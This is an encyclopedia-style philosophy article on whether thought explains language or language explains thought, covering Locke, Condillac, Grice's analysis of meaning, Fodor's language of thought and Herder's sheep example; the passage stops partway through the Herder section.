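# Thought and Language: Expressivist and Instrumentalist Accounts of Which Explains Which

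## What it means for thought or language to come first

Philosophers of mind and language disagree about whether thinking explains speaking or speaking explains thinking. On the instrumentalist conception, thoughts have their content independently of language, which we use to record and communicate them. On the expressivist conception, we cannot understand what a thought is apart from the possibility of expressing it. Most European philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries took the instrumentalist conception for granted. Johann Gottfried Herder originated the expressivist conception, arguing in 1772 that reflection already involves language. In recent decades, its prominent defenders have been Charles Taylor and Robert Brandom, the latter in *Articulating Reasons*.

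Both sides can begin from the experience of knowing what one wants to say before finding the words. Matt Weiner, in a review of Eli Alshanetsky's *Articulating a Thought* (2019), retells the book's main example, in which someone at a seminar thinks of an objection but cannot put it into words. Writing it down takes her a long time and several false starts, but she ends with a sentence that she recognises as the objection she had all along. In *Saying what one thinks*, Salje (2025) describes a shopper who has a thought about a friend that makes her sad at once, though she cannot say what the thought is. She wonders whether she is just bored with hearing about the friend's job, but rejects that as close but wrong. She then realises she was thinking that the friend is deeply unhappy at work and will do nothing about it, because she mistakes her unhappiness for ordinary grumbling.

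An instrumentalist will naturally say that in these cases the thought was there from the start and only the words were missing, since otherwise the shopper could not have known that her first attempt was wrong. Alshanetsky adds that the woman at the seminar, while working out her objection, might think of others that fit everything she could have told us about it in advance (that it counts against this speaker, that it depends on a tension in a certain claim), and she would still know that they were not the one she had. He concludes that she had a determinate thought before she had any words for it.

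An expressivist would more readily say that no finished thought existed before the sentence did. Alshanetsky calls such views "deflationist" and argues against them. In a moderate version, the woman begins with a list of features that the objection must have, and she feels that she has found it when a sentence fits the list. In a radical version, she has only the project of formulating an objection, with no fixed criteria of success. Salje proposes that what came to the shopper was "a mere jumble of associated contents", which she had to work on in words before it had a form that a sentence could express. The words she needed were all ordinary ones, so vocabulary was not the obstacle. Weiner has some sympathy with the deflationists. He imagines learning a formal system and finding in it the precise expression of an idea he had previously held only vaguely. The system must have added something,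 because he could not have had it in mind before he learned it, and he suspects that the same may be true whenever someone cannot put a thought into words at all.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considers someone writing a letter who looks for the right expression. This description suggests that the thoughts are already there and only need translating, a picture that Wittgenstein allows fits some cases better than others. The writer may surrender to a mood and find that the expression comes, try to describe an image, or look for the German equivalent of an English phrase. That seems right, so everyday cases do little to settle the dispute between instrumentalists and expressivists, who may agree about the order of events and still disagree about what a thought is. An instrumentalist can grant that the shopper's thought was half-formed, as long as its content, once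 formed, did not depend on language. The objection may have been complete before its sentence, and an expressivist can accept this if it was that particular objection only because the person who had it could in principle express it.

### Thought, content and expression

In this dispute, a thought is a state or episode with a content that can be true or false, such as judging that the door is locked. An intention is a state of being set on doing something, and its content is what one is to do. A thought and a sentence can have the same content. In *Language and Thought*, Davies (1996) gives the example of Bruce, who believes that boomerangs seldom come back and expresses the belief by saying "Boomerangs seldom come back." The question is whether the meaning of his sentence depends on the content of his belief, the content depends on the meaning, or each depends on the other.

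To express a thought is to do something that makes it manifest, usually by speaking or writing but sometimes by a gesture or an action. Wittgenstein describes a man who tests his pen while writing, makes a face and carries on with a gesture of resignation, where another man might have said that the pen was blunt but would do. Smith, in *Expressivism in Brandom and Taylor*, identifies two features of the ordinary idea of expression. The first is that expressing something is an activity, as smiling is. The second is that expression can bring something into being, as when a coach tells skilled players to stop worrying about instructions and express themselves, and they produce a move that nobody had planned. Even a smile, he notes, seems to help make the feeling what it is as well as showing it. According to Smith, Brandom builds mainly on the first feature and Taylor on the second. An instrumentalist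 accepts that expression is an activity but will deny that expressing a thought gives it its content.

### Four kinds of priority

According to Davies, X has priority over Y if Y depends on X but X does not depend on Y. This definition does not specify the kind of dependence, and for thought and language there are four kinds to distinguish.

- Priority in time, within one episode: this thought occurs before this sentence.
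- Priority in development: a child, or a species, thinks before it has any command of language.
- Priority in what a thing consists in: thought is part of what makes something a piece of language, while language is no part of what makes something a thought, or the other way round. If language is part of what makes something the thought it is, language is constitutive of thought, which is more than causing it or conveying it.
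- Priority in explanation: one can understand what thought is without bringing in language and then understand language through thought, or the other way round.

Davies draws slightly different distinctions. His analytical priority is priority in explanation. His ontological priority concerns whether there can be thought without language, a question that bears on both development and constitution. He adds epistemological priority, which concerns how we find out what people think. Donald Davidson, for instance, held that nobody can discover in detail what a person believes without interpreting what the person says. That could be true even if beliefs did not depend on language, just as a doctor may have to ask a patient where it hurts even though the pain does not depend on the answer.

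One thing can come before another in time and still depend on it for its explanation. A cheque comes before the payment, but nobody could explain what a cheque is without mentioning payment. Wittgenstein argues similarly that the intention to say a sentence can come before the utterance but still depends on the ability to speak. He imagines an objector who says that a speaker surely intends the whole construction of a sentence as he begins it, so the sentence must already have existed in his mind. Wittgenstein replies that nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist, and that when a speaker does intend a sentence in advance, he can do so because he speaks the language.

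This example would be a weak argument for expressivism because it concerns an intention to produce a sentence, which involves language in a way that an intention to lock the door does not obviously do. But it does show that what comes first in time need not come first in explanation. The same is true when words come before thought. A child can recite that the earth goes round the sun years before she understands it, and an instrumentalist can accept this without weakening their position.

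Priority in development bears more closely on the dispute, since a creature with thoughts but no language would show that language is not constitutive of thought in general. William James believed that the recollections of Mr Ballard, a deaf man, were evidence of thought without speech. Ballard remembered asking himself how the world came into being two or three years before he began to learn written language. Wittgenstein, who quotes the passage, wants to ask Ballard whether he is sure that this is the correct translation of his wordless thought into words. He does not claim that Ballard's memory deceives him, and says he does not know what conclusions to draw from it. Ballard also reported that he already communicated with his family in natural signs and pantomime, so even an accurate memory would show only that he thought before he had English, which an expressivist could accept.

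The dispute is mainly about constitution and explanation. If language is part of what makes something a thought, then an account of thought that omits language is incomplete, so a claim about constitution implies one about explanation. The reverse inference is less safe. A philosopher might explain thinking on the model of speaking without holding that thinking consists of speech, just as physicists have explained the behaviour of gases on the model of colliding balls, though no gas consists of balls. And even if two things always occur together, it doesn't follow that each must figure in the explanation of the other. As Davies points out, one could agree with Davidson that there is no thought without language, and that we can't find out what people think without interpreting their speech, and still reject his further claim that the two notions have to be explained together.

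### Three orders of explanation

In the introduction to his book, Brandom lays out the choices that a theory of concepts must make. Should it begin with what concept users share with other creatures, or with what sets them apart? Should it explain how people use concepts by the concepts' content, or the content by the use? Do concepts belong first to mind or to language? Is using concepts a kind of representing or a kind of expressing? What distinguishes conceptual activity from everything else? Brandom says that he is locating his own answers among the alternatives and not yet arguing for them. The third question concerns the order of explanation between thought and language, and the fourth introduces expressivism.

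According to Brandom, philosophers from Descartes to Kant held that concepts belong first to the mind and gave language a "secondary, late-coming, merely instrumental role", that of communicating thoughts already complete inside the individual. The best-known twentieth-century version of this thought-first order is the programme of the British philosopher Paul Grice, who tried to analyse what words mean in terms of the beliefs and intentions of the people who use them. Davies notes that Grice did not explain how beliefs and intentions get their content, which a full thought-first theory would have to do. He also reports a wide consensus that the programme cannot succeed. However, other philosophers have offered accounts of mental content that do not appeal to language, so the failure of Grice's analysis would not by itself refute the thought-first order.

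The language-first order reverses this. Michael Dummett held that judgment is the outward act of assertion taken inward. Brandom groups him with Wilfrid Sellars and Peter Geach as philosophers who think speech can be understood by itself and then used as a model for thinking, which they conceive as a kind of inner saying. Defenders of this view must explain what asserting that the door is locked consists in, without appealing to the speaker's believing it or wanting anyone else to believe it. Davies remarks that it would be no surprise if an account with such limited resources showed hints of behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about minds is really talk about outward behaviour.

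On the neither-first view, thought and language each require the other. Davidson, who argued that a believer must also be an interpreter of speech, held that neither is enough to explain the other. Brandom calls such a view "relational" and adopts it himself, describing claiming and believing as two sides of one coin. He means that neither activity makes sense without the other, and that whatever a person can believe is the sort of thing a person can claim. This does not require people to assert everything they believe or believe everything they assert.

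Davies also lists a fourth possibility, that thought and language are unrelated. A logician can define a language as a set of expressions and a function that assigns a proposition to each sentence, which specifies what the sentences mean without referring to anyone's beliefs. But Davies finds the possibility implausible for a language that people actually use, and it plays little part in the dispute.

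A thought-first philosopher may object that explaining two things only through each other explains neither. One answer is that buying and selling can't be explained one before the other, but describing a sale explains both. Brandom's position has this structure. He holds that we understand believing and asserting by abstracting each from the process of asserting what one believes. The comparison is open to question, though, because buying requires a seller, but people often think things they never say.

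### Why reversing the order is not yet expressivism

A language-first theory, Brandom writes, "just turns the classical early modern approach on its head". It keeps the assumption that either thought or language can be understood by itself and can therefore explain the other. The only change is that language now explains thought. Such a theory is also compatible with the old idea that meaning is a matter of representation, since a philosopher could hold that words get their meaning by standing for things and that thoughts get theirs from words. According to Smith, Taylor and Brandom both reject that idea too, and hold that expression comes before representation in the explanation of meaning.

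Brandom reaches his version of expressivism by revising a simple case, in which a feeling produces a gesture. The feeling and the gesture seem to be two separate things, either of which could be described without the other. In more interesting cases, he proposes, to express something is to make explicit what was implicit, by turning something one can do into something one can say. A fluent speaker who has always put her adjectives in the right order does this when she manages to state the rule. Making something explicit in this way requires concepts. The implicit and the explicit may also no longer be separable, since there may be no way to specify what was implicit in her practice except through what would make it explicit. Brandom therefore holds that "what is expressed must be understood in terms of the possibility of expressing it".

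The word "possibility" allows Brandom to accommodate silent thinking. His view is compatible with secrets and with the many thoughts that people never get round to voicing, but a thinker with no means of expression at all would be a serious problem for it. Brandom says that his relational expressivism entails the neither-first view. The converse does not hold, because one can arrive at the neither-first view, as Davidson did, from premises about belief and interpretation that do not use the notion of expression.

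### Two other doctrines

The name "expressivism" also belongs to a theory of moral language, one form of which is called emotivism. Emotivists hold that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing disapproval and trying to produce the same disapproval in her hearer, not describing a moral fact. Smith reports that Taylor objects to this theory because it treats moral talk as a means of producing effects in other people and because it assumes a value-free natural world onto which human beings project their values. On the order of explanation, emotivism as Smith describes it is closer to the instrumentalists than to Herder, since it allows disapproval to be fully intelligible before anyone voices it, but a person could consistently accept emotivism and reject Herder's expressivism, or the reverse.

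Expressivism is also distinct from the claim that different languages produce different thoughts, usually named after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Expressivism concerns what it takes to have thoughts at all, so it could be true even if humanity had only ever spoken one language. An instrumentalist can still accept that the vocabulary people grow up with affects what they notice. Some comparisons between languages even presuppose that thought comes first. Wittgenstein mentions a French politician who wrote that French is peculiar in that its words occur in the order in which one thinks them, which makes sense only if thoughts have an order of their own before any language gives them one.

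## The instrumentalist account: thoughts first, words as their signs

Anyone who holds that thoughts come first has to explain how a creature that can already think comes to make sounds that mean something. They can't assume at any step that the sounds already have meanings, or the explanation would be circular. Locke started from ideas, Condillac from instinctive cries and Grice from speakers' intentions. Jerry Fodor later argued that nobody could learn a language without already having an inner one to think in.

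### Locke: words as signs of ideas

Locke, in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), observes that parrots can learn to make articulate sounds but still have no language, because they cannot use the sounds as signs of ideas. An idea, for Locke, is whatever a mind has before it when it thinks, such as the colour yellow or a triangle. In the next chapter, he writes that a man's thoughts are all "within his own breast, invisible and hidden from others". Since people cannot enjoy the benefits of society without communicating, they had to find outward signs for their ideas, and they settled on sounds because sounds are quick to make and plentiful. Locke argues that the link between a sound and an idea is a matter of choice, since all human beings would speak the same language if it were natural.

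On this account, a word directly stands only for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. Locke's reason is that a speaker cannot make a word the sign of something he has no idea of. In his example, a child who has noticed only the bright yellow colour of gold uses "gold" for that colour, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who has also noticed the metal's weight uses the word for a different idea. Communication succeeds when the hearer has attached the same word to an idea like the speaker's.

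We would ordinarily say the child has misunderstood the word, but Locke's account implies that he has only given it a meaning of his own. Locke knew that speakers suppose their words match other people's ideas and things in the world, but he did not count this supposition as part of what the words immediately mean. A passage from Condillac, which Tiercelin (2020) reproduces in *Sémiotique et ontologie* for her lectures at the Collège de France, sharpens this difficulty. Suppose that what I call blue has always looked to me the way what you call green looks to you, and vice versa. We will still agree that meadows are green and the sky is blue, and we will understand each other. If "green" stood for the look of the thing, we would be talking about different colours without ever finding out.

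An instrumentalist can answer that an idea of green is an idea of whatever meadows regularly produce in us, however it looks from the inside. This seems right, but it means that something before the mind is an idea of green only if it also stands in the right relation to meadows. Locke's successors had to say what that relation is.

### Condillac's two children

Locke assumed that the mind could already reflect, compare and reason before it used words. According to Tani's *Espressione, rappresentazione, giudizio* (2024), words in Locke's theory serve a mind whose main operations are already complete, helping it fix its thoughts and pass them on. Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, a French priest who admired Locke, wanted to explain how reflection arises. In his *Essay on the Origin of Human Knowledge* (1746), he distinguishes three kinds of sign, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's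 *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac* describes as follows.

- Accidental signs are things we have often met together with something else, so that one brings the other to mind. A cock's crow makes us think of dawn.
- Natural signs are the cries and gestures that we instinctively produce when we are afraid, hungry or in pain. We do not intend to communicate anything by them.
- Instituted signs are ones that we produce in order to make someone think of something.

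The same sound can be more than one kind of sign. A scream is a natural sign when fear forces it out of someone, but an instituted sign when she produces it to warn a friend. Similarly, a cock's crow is an accidental sign of dawn, and it becomes an instituted one when someone imitates it to indicate dawn. Condillac therefore has to explain how people come to use a sound on purpose, and to do this he imagines two children.

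The children, a boy and a girl, get lost in a desert some time after the biblical Flood, before they know the use of any sign. As Aarsleff translates the passage in *The origin and progress of language* (2012), Condillac excludes Adam and Eve because God had specially enabled them to reflect and to share their thoughts. While the children live apart, hunger may remind one of them of a fruit tree seen the day before, but the memory soon fades and the child cannot recall it at will. According to a commentary in Anthropoetics, which quotes the eighteenth-century English translation, once the children live together, one wants something out of reach, cries out and strains towards it. The other sees this, looks at the same object, suffers at seeing the first child suffer, and helps. Condillac insists that both act by instinct alone and that neither thinks, "I must make these movements so that my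 companion will help me."

After many repetitions, each child connects the cries and movements with what the other is feeling, and each becomes able to recall them at will. Finally, a child who was frightened in a certain place makes the first instituted sign by imitating the cries and movements of fear to keep the other from going there. In later works Condillac added an account of how signs acquired parts. A frightened person points, grimaces and shouts all at once, but an onlooker takes these in one after another, attending first to the animal she is pointing at and then to her terrified face. To be better understood, the frightened person learns to produce them in sequence, and in doing so learns to separate her own ideas. Spoken words come later and gradually replace gestures.

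The important step is from recognising a cry to using it. Condillac himself asked how people could acquire reflection by using signs, since it seems that nobody could choose a sign and attach an idea to it without already being able to reflect (quoted in Tiercelin 2021, *Sémiotique et ontologie (suite et fin)*). He answered that reflection and the use of signs grow together. A little control over a cry makes a little reflection possible, which gives more control. The commentator in Anthropoetics replies that if habit were enough to turn instinctive cries into signs, it should do the same for animals. Herder also objected that Condillac never explains the leap, and made this the starting point of his own argument about reflection. Condillac's answer avoids circularity, since each stage can depend on the one before, but he doesn't explain why only human beings began this process.

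In 1764 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised another problem about how language began. He argued, in a passage Tiercelin quotes, that an artificial language requires an agreement about what its signs mean, and that people cannot reach an agreement without signs, so some language must come before every artificial one. Reid concluded that we naturally understand faces, gestures and tones of voice, as when an infant is frightened by an angry look without having learned what it means. Condillac agreed that we are born producing such signs but denied that we are born understanding them. He also had a reply to the regress, which is that the warning cry can acquire its use without any agreement because each child already knows what usually makes the other cry out like that.

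It is less clear that Condillac held the instrumentalist conception in full. He called gestures, sounds, numerals and letters instruments foreign to our ideas. He also imagined a man whom God created as an adult with perfect reason. This man would invent words only after forming the ideas they stood for, so his language would be free of ambiguity. But Condillac thought that without instituted signs we would have no control over our imagination and no distinct idea of any number above six. As evidence he cited a boy who grew up among bears in the forests between Lithuania and Poland and who, after learning to speak, could not remember his earlier life. This is weak evidence, since few people remember their first years however early they learned to talk, and the deaf man Ballard reported that he could remember his earlier life. Condillac seems to have been thought-first about perceptions and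 needs but closer to neither-first about reflection.

### Grice's analysis of meaning

Grice (1957) tried to explain linguistic meaning in terms of people's intentions rather than their ideas. His paper *Meaning* begins with two senses of the verb "to mean". A doctor who says that a patient's spots mean measles is wrong if the patient doesn't have measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice calls the first sense natural and the second nonnatural, and only the second belongs to language.

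Grice first rejects the view that a sign's meaning is its tendency to result from a certain belief and to produce the same belief in others. People who are going to a dance tend to put on a tail coat, and those who see them tend to conclude that they are going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean anything in the nonnatural sense. Intending to produce the belief is not enough either. A murderer who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect its owner, but he does not tell the detective anything. Intending the audience to recognise this intention is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise this intention, but he does not tell her so, because the head would convince her by itself.

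Grice's proposal adds a link between the belief and the recognition. The University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning* sets it out as three intentions. A speaker means that something is so, by an utterance, if she intends:

1. that her audience should believe it;
2. that the audience should recognise the first intention;
3. that the audience should come to believe it by means of this recognition.

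Grice uses "utterance" for anything that might carry a meaning, including gestures and drawings. In his main example, I show Mr X a photograph or a drawing of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if I had left it in his room by accident, so his suspicion doesn't depend on my intention and the third clause fails. With the drawing, I intend Mr X to believe that Mr Y has been too familiar with his wife, which satisfies the first clause, and to see that I am trying to inform him and not just doodling, which satisfies the second. Since anyone can draw anything, the drawing gives him a reason to believe this only if he takes me to be trying to inform him. The third clause therefore holds too, and I meant by the drawing that Mr Y had been unduly familiar.

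Requests follow the same pattern, with an action as the intended effect. If I want a greedy man to leave the room, I can throw a pound note out of the window or point to the door. Either can get him out, but only the pointing works through his recognising that I want him to leave. Grice adds that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason for the response, not merely cause it. If someone blushed whenever he recognised that a grunt was intended to make him blush, the grunt would not thereby mean anything.

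These examples matter for the order of explanation because they contain no words. According to the British Academy's *Paul Grice*, Grice wanted to explain what a speaker means on an occasion wholly through the speaker's intentions, without using any semantic concepts, and then to use this account of speaker meaning to explain the meaning of language.

The three clauses turned out to be insufficient. Suppose I plant evidence that your roof leaks, knowing that you are watching from behind a hedge and that you think I haven't seen you. I intend you to believe that the roof leaks, to recognise that I want you to believe it, and to believe it because you think I would not go to such trouble over a falsehood. All three clauses hold, but I have not told you that the roof leaks, because my plan depends on your not knowing that I can see you. P. F. Strawson, Grice's former pupil, published a case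 of this kind in 1964. If we add a fourth intention, a more elaborate deception can satisfy that one too. Stephen Schiffer, the American philosopher who developed the programme furthest, proposed in *Meaning* (1972) that the speaker's intentions must be mutually known, so that speaker and hearer each know them, know that the other knows them, and so on.

### From speakers' intentions to sentences

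The next step is to explain what a sentence means apart from any particular use of it. Grice suggests, as a first attempt, that it means whatever people generally intend to bring about by uttering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, his basic idea was to explain the lasting meaning of a type of sentence through what particular utterances of it meant.

A villager who wants to tell a neighbour that the bridge is down might whistle twice and mime a fall, and he works out what she intends. The next time, both remember the whistles, so she leaves out the mime. Other villagers start whistling twice because they expect to be understood, and hearers understand because they expect the whistles to go with that intention. Two whistles now mean in the village that the bridge is down. In 1969, David Lewis described such conventions as regularities that people keep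 to because they expect others to do the same. These conventions require no prior agreement, so they offer a further answer to Reid.

However, most sentences have never been uttered before, so nobody can have a habit of intending something by them. Their meaning must come from their words and how those words fit together. Grice later proposed that speakers have procedures for individual words and for combining them, which together produce a procedure for each whole sentence. Someone with procedures for "the door" and "is locked" will know what to use "The door is locked" for, even if she has never heard it.

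A remaining objection is that hearers usually find out what a speaker intends by knowing what her words mean, and seldom the other way round. Instrumentalists reply that this gives words only epistemological priority. The reply works as long as someone can have the relevant intentions before having the words. Whether this is possible for intentions as complicated as those Grice describes is a further question.

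### Can small children mean anything?

A two-year-old who says "juice gone" seems to mean something by it. On Grice's analysis, she must intend her mother to recognise that she intends her mother to believe that the juice has gone. This seems to require an understanding of both belief and intention. But in the best-known tests, children have to predict where someone with a mistaken belief will look for an object, and they generally start to answer correctly at around four, long after they have begun to talk. A more serious problem for the instrumentalist is that children may learn a good deal about beliefs from conversation. If so, intentions about other people's beliefs can't explain how children become able to converse.

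Grice did not think that speakers consciously run through the clauses. He disclaims any intention of "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He says we judge what people intend in speech as we judge what they intend elsewhere, by what would make sense in the context. When a man calls for a pump at a fire, we know he does not want a bicycle pump, without supposing that he considered the possibility. This answers the objection that we never notice having such intentions, but not the objection about children, since even an unconscious intention to make someone believe something seems to require a grasp of what believing is.

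A better reply is that a child can mean something with simpler intentions than Grice's full analysis requires. Grice's intended effects include actions, as when I point a man to the door. A child who holds up an empty cup while looking at her mother may intend her mother to fill it and to attend to the gesture as addressed to her. Richard Moore argued in 2017 that acts like this have the structure Grice described, without requiring a concept of belief or several layers of intentions about intentions. If he is right, children could start with simple requests and acquire the more demanding intentions as they learn to talk. But then language helps to produce some of the thoughts that Grice's full analysis relies on, and only the simplest kinds of meaning would rest on thoughts that don't depend on language. Studies of infants and animals provide evidence about how much a creature without language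 can intend.

### Why Schiffer gave up the programme

Schiffer abandoned the Gricean programme in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987). The right clauses were hard to find, but his main reason concerned the content of beliefs and intentions, which Grice uses to explain the meaning of sounds. Schiffer held that this would fully explain meaning only if content could be explained without appealing to meaning again. He examined the available theories of content, including the views that believing something is standing in a relation to a proposition, that it is standing in a relation to a sentence (perhaps an inner one), and that content comes from a state's causal role in the mind. He argued that all of them fail and that there is no correct theory of the kind philosophers had been looking for.

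An instrumentalist can accept much of this. The thought-first order requires only that the content of thoughts does not depend on language, so it could be true even if nobody could reduce that content to anything simpler. Schiffer's argument doesn't support the opposing view either, since he thought that theories of linguistic meaning had equally serious problems. But an instrumentalist who says no more than this has explained words through thoughts without explaining the content of thoughts, and Davies also found Grice's account incomplete on this point.

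### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language, which philosophers often call Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of an inner word for whales and another for mammals, which combine into an inner sentence meaning that whales are mammals. To believe this is to have the right psychological relation to the inner sentence. Mentalese is distinct from languages such as English and French, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes it as a structure common to all human thought. Although Fodor called it a language, he therefore still put thought before language in the sense that expressivists have in mind. His best-known argument concerns how anyone could learn a word.

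1. To learn a word such as "dog" is to learn what it applies to.
2. The only way to learn this is to form a hypothesis, of the form "'dog' applies to a thing just in case it is such-and-such", and to test it against examples.
3. To form the hypothesis, the learner must be able to represent what the "such-and-such" stands for.
4. A child learning her first language cannot yet represent it in that language, and she has no other public language to use.
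5. So she must have an inner medium that can already represent whatever the word applies to.

A child might first suppose that "dog" applies to anything with four legs, and drop this hypothesis when her father corrects her for calling a cat a dog. She might then try "four-legged animal that barks", and later meet a dog that doesn't bark. She has learned the word when her hypothesis picks out dogs and nothing else, but by then she has an inner expression that picks out exactly what "dog" does. On Fodor's view, learning the word has given her a label for something she could already think about.

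One objection is that this account may lead to a regress, since if we need an inner language to learn English, we might need another to learn the inner one. Fodor replies that we don't learn the inner one. Similarly, a computer can run its machine code because of how it was built, without first translating the code into anything else. Another objection appeals to Wittgenstein, who argued that there can't be a language whose words refer to sensations only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* finds little threat in this objection. An inner word for whales refers to whales, not to a private sensation.

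The conclusion is hard to accept when we apply it to every word. Children would have to be born able to represent carburettors and bureaucrats, and Hilary Putnam objected in 1988 that evolution could not have prepared us for things that did not yet exist. This objection isn't decisive as it stands, since our immune systems can make antibodies to substances that none of our ancestors met. A Fodorian could also say that we build the idea of a carburettor from simpler ones, such as mixing, fuel and air. But Fodor himself thought that very few words have definitions of this kind, and by 2008 he had decided that his earlier arguments didn't go far enough, because they allowed that people might learn complex concepts.

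Many critics would reject the second premise. A child might learn "dog" by imitation and correction, as she learns to ride a bicycle, without ever forming a hypothesis about the word. Fodor's defenders answer that she has learned the word only if evidence about dogs guided the change in her. Someone who acquired Latin by swallowing a pill, they point out, would not have learned it. But evidence can guide a change without the learner stating a hypothesis. A child who falls off a bicycle gets evidence that she is leaning too far, and she can correct her balance without any theory of balance. I think the argument shows that learning a word requires some prior ability to tell things apart, but not that this ability amounts to having an equivalent inner word.

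### Productivity and systematicity

Two further arguments do not depend on how we learn words. Fodor adapted them to thought from Noam Chomsky's arguments about language, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. The first is about productivity: there seems to be no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. She can think that whales are mammals, that Ann believes that whales are mammals, that Ben doubts that Ann believes it, and so on. A finite brain could have this capacity if it built thoughts by recombining a limited stock of parts. A critic may point out that nobody has more than a finite number of thoughts, so the unlimited capacity is an idealisation.

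The argument from systematicity avoids this problem. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and we can explain this by saying that both sentences have the same parts in different positions. If anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, then thoughts must have parts too. Fodor connected the two cases in *Psychosemantics* (1987). According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, his reasoning depends on the premise that the function of language is to express thought, so that to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses.

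An expressivist has no reason to accept this link if it means that the thought's structure came first. She can agree that our thoughts are systematic and say that learning to think in sentences made them so. To rule this out, Fodor needs systematic thought in creatures without sentences, which he believed existed in animals. Even then, inner sentences might not be the only explanation. A map that can show the well north of the barn can also show the barn north of the well, and no part of it is a word. So the instrumentalist can put thought first without committing herself to an inner language.

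### What gives the inner medium its content

Whatever the medium is, something must make one part of it about whales and another about mammals. Fodor couldn't say that thinkers agree on what their inner words mean, or that they intend anything by them, because agreements and intentions already have contents. He appealed instead to causes, holding that the inner word for horses means horse because horses cause it to occur. But on a dark night a cow may cause it too. A theory of content must leave room for such mistakes, and a simple causal theory doesn't, because it implies that the word means horse-or-cow-at-night and so applies correctly to the cow.

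Fodor's solution, also in *Psychosemantics*, was that one causal connection depends on the other. Cows sometimes trigger the inner word only because horses do. If horses did not trigger it, cows wouldn't either, but horses would trigger it even if cows never did. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, appeal to biological function. On this view, a state in a frog represents a fly because evolution preserved the mechanism for helping frogs catch flies, and the state is mistaken when a pellet sets it off. Neither theory mentions language, so the instrumentalist could use either to supply what Grice left out. But Fodor's critics doubt that anything makes one connection depend on the other unless the inner word already means horse, and it is hard to say whether the frog's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things.

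Both theories are most plausible for things a creature can detect. They are much less plausible for "seldom", "if", or the shopper's thought that her friend mistakes her unhappiness for ordinary grumbling. Nothing in the world causes us to think "if" in the way that horses cause us to think of horses. It is more natural to say that a thought contains the idea of "if" because of what follows from it. For example, someone who thinks that the match is off if it rains, and then sees rain, concludes that the match is off. An instrumentalist can treat this as a fact about how one inner state leads to another. She must then explain why some of these transitions are correct and others mistaken, since people often draw the wrong conclusion from an "if" and still mean the same thing by it.

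## Herder's argument that reflection already involves language

In his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (*Abhandlung über den Ursprung der Sprache*), Herder argued that a human being cannot even recognise a sheep without something that already works as a word. Locke and Fodor, by contrast, both assumed that people could think about sheep before they had any public word for them, so that learning the word only added a label. Herder's treatise won a prize from the Berlin Academy in 1771 and was published the following year. The Academy had asked whether human beings, left to their natural abilities, could have invented language, and by what means.

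### Why a cry is not yet a word

"Already as an animal, the human being has language," Herder writes at the start of the *Treatise on the Origin of Language*. He means that strong feelings force cries out of us, as they do out of other animals. The Greek hero Philoctetes, alone and in pain on a desert island, groans although nobody can hear him. Such cries also pass feeling on to other creatures, much as one vibrating string sets off another. Herder calls this a language of feeling and finds traces of it in interjections. A faint "ah" may express love or despair, and we can tell which only from the speaker's face and situation.

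Herder says that every animal except the fish voices its feelings, yet none has made even a beginning of human language. However much we refine a cry, he argues, it will not become a word until someone with understanding uses it on purpose. An instrumentalist can agree. Grice would say that a groan means pain only in the way that spots mean measles.

### The charge against Condillac

Condillac had tried to explain how cries became words through long habit, using a story of two children lost in a desert. Herder objects that Condillac either assumes language from the start or describes events that couldn't have happened in the order he gives. The children know no signs when they meet, yet they immediately have dealings with each other. These dealings are supposed to teach them which thoughts go with which cries, but to learn that, they would already need to understand what it is for a sign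 to stand for something. Condillac later says that people agreed on their first words because they uttered them in circumstances where everyone was bound to connect them with the same ideas. Herder summarizes this as the claim that words arose because they already existed.

Herder's objection is unfair to Condillac's account of the first meeting. Condillac's children respond to each other by instinct, and a child who suffers at the sight of another's suffering needs no idea of a sign. Herder himself had just said that cries spread feeling in this way. His objection is much stronger against the later step, in which a child imitates a cry of fear to keep the other away from a dangerous place. The child who gives this warning takes the cry to stand for the danger, whereas a child who hears a cry and runs away is reacting to it as a dog reacts to thunder. Repetition could make a child run sooner,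 but it isn't clear how it could turn running away into warning. Charles Taylor later took up this part of the charge in his own account of language.

Tani reports that historians still disagree about how much Herder and Condillac differed. Aarsleff, who translated Condillac's *Essay*, thinks Herder was much less original than his admirers suppose, because Condillac gave the question its characteristic eighteenth-century form.

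### The sheep and its bleating

Herder explains what Condillac left out by comparing human beings with other animals. Each animal, he says, has a sphere of life, and the narrower the sphere, the sharper its senses and the stronger its drives. A bee builds its cells with great skill and can do nothing else. Human beings have no such sphere, so their senses are duller, but no drive fixes their attention on a single thing. The link between narrow spheres and sharp senses is doubtful, since rats live almost anywhere and still have an excellent sense of smell. But his argument depends only on the claim that human attention is free.

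Herder calls the resulting condition *Besonnenheit*, or reflection. He insists that it changes how all our powers work, rather than adding a separate faculty of reason to an animal's mind. We not only know, want and do things but also know that we do. Reflection begins, he writes, when the soul can pick out one wave from "the whole ocean of sensations" (*Philosophical Writings*, trans. Michael Forster, 2002) and be conscious of attending to it. The person then finds a characteristic mark, a feature by which he can tell that this is one particular object and no other.

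Herder's example is a sheep. A hungry wolf sees it as prey and a ram in heat sees it as a mate, and in both cases instinct takes over. A human being who only wants to get to know the sheep can look at it calmly. He notices that it is white, soft and woolly, but he is still looking for a mark to recognise it by. Then the sheep bleats, and the sound makes a stronger impression on him than anything he has seen or felt of it. When the sheep comes back, he looks for a mark again until it bleats, and then he recognises it as "the bleating one".

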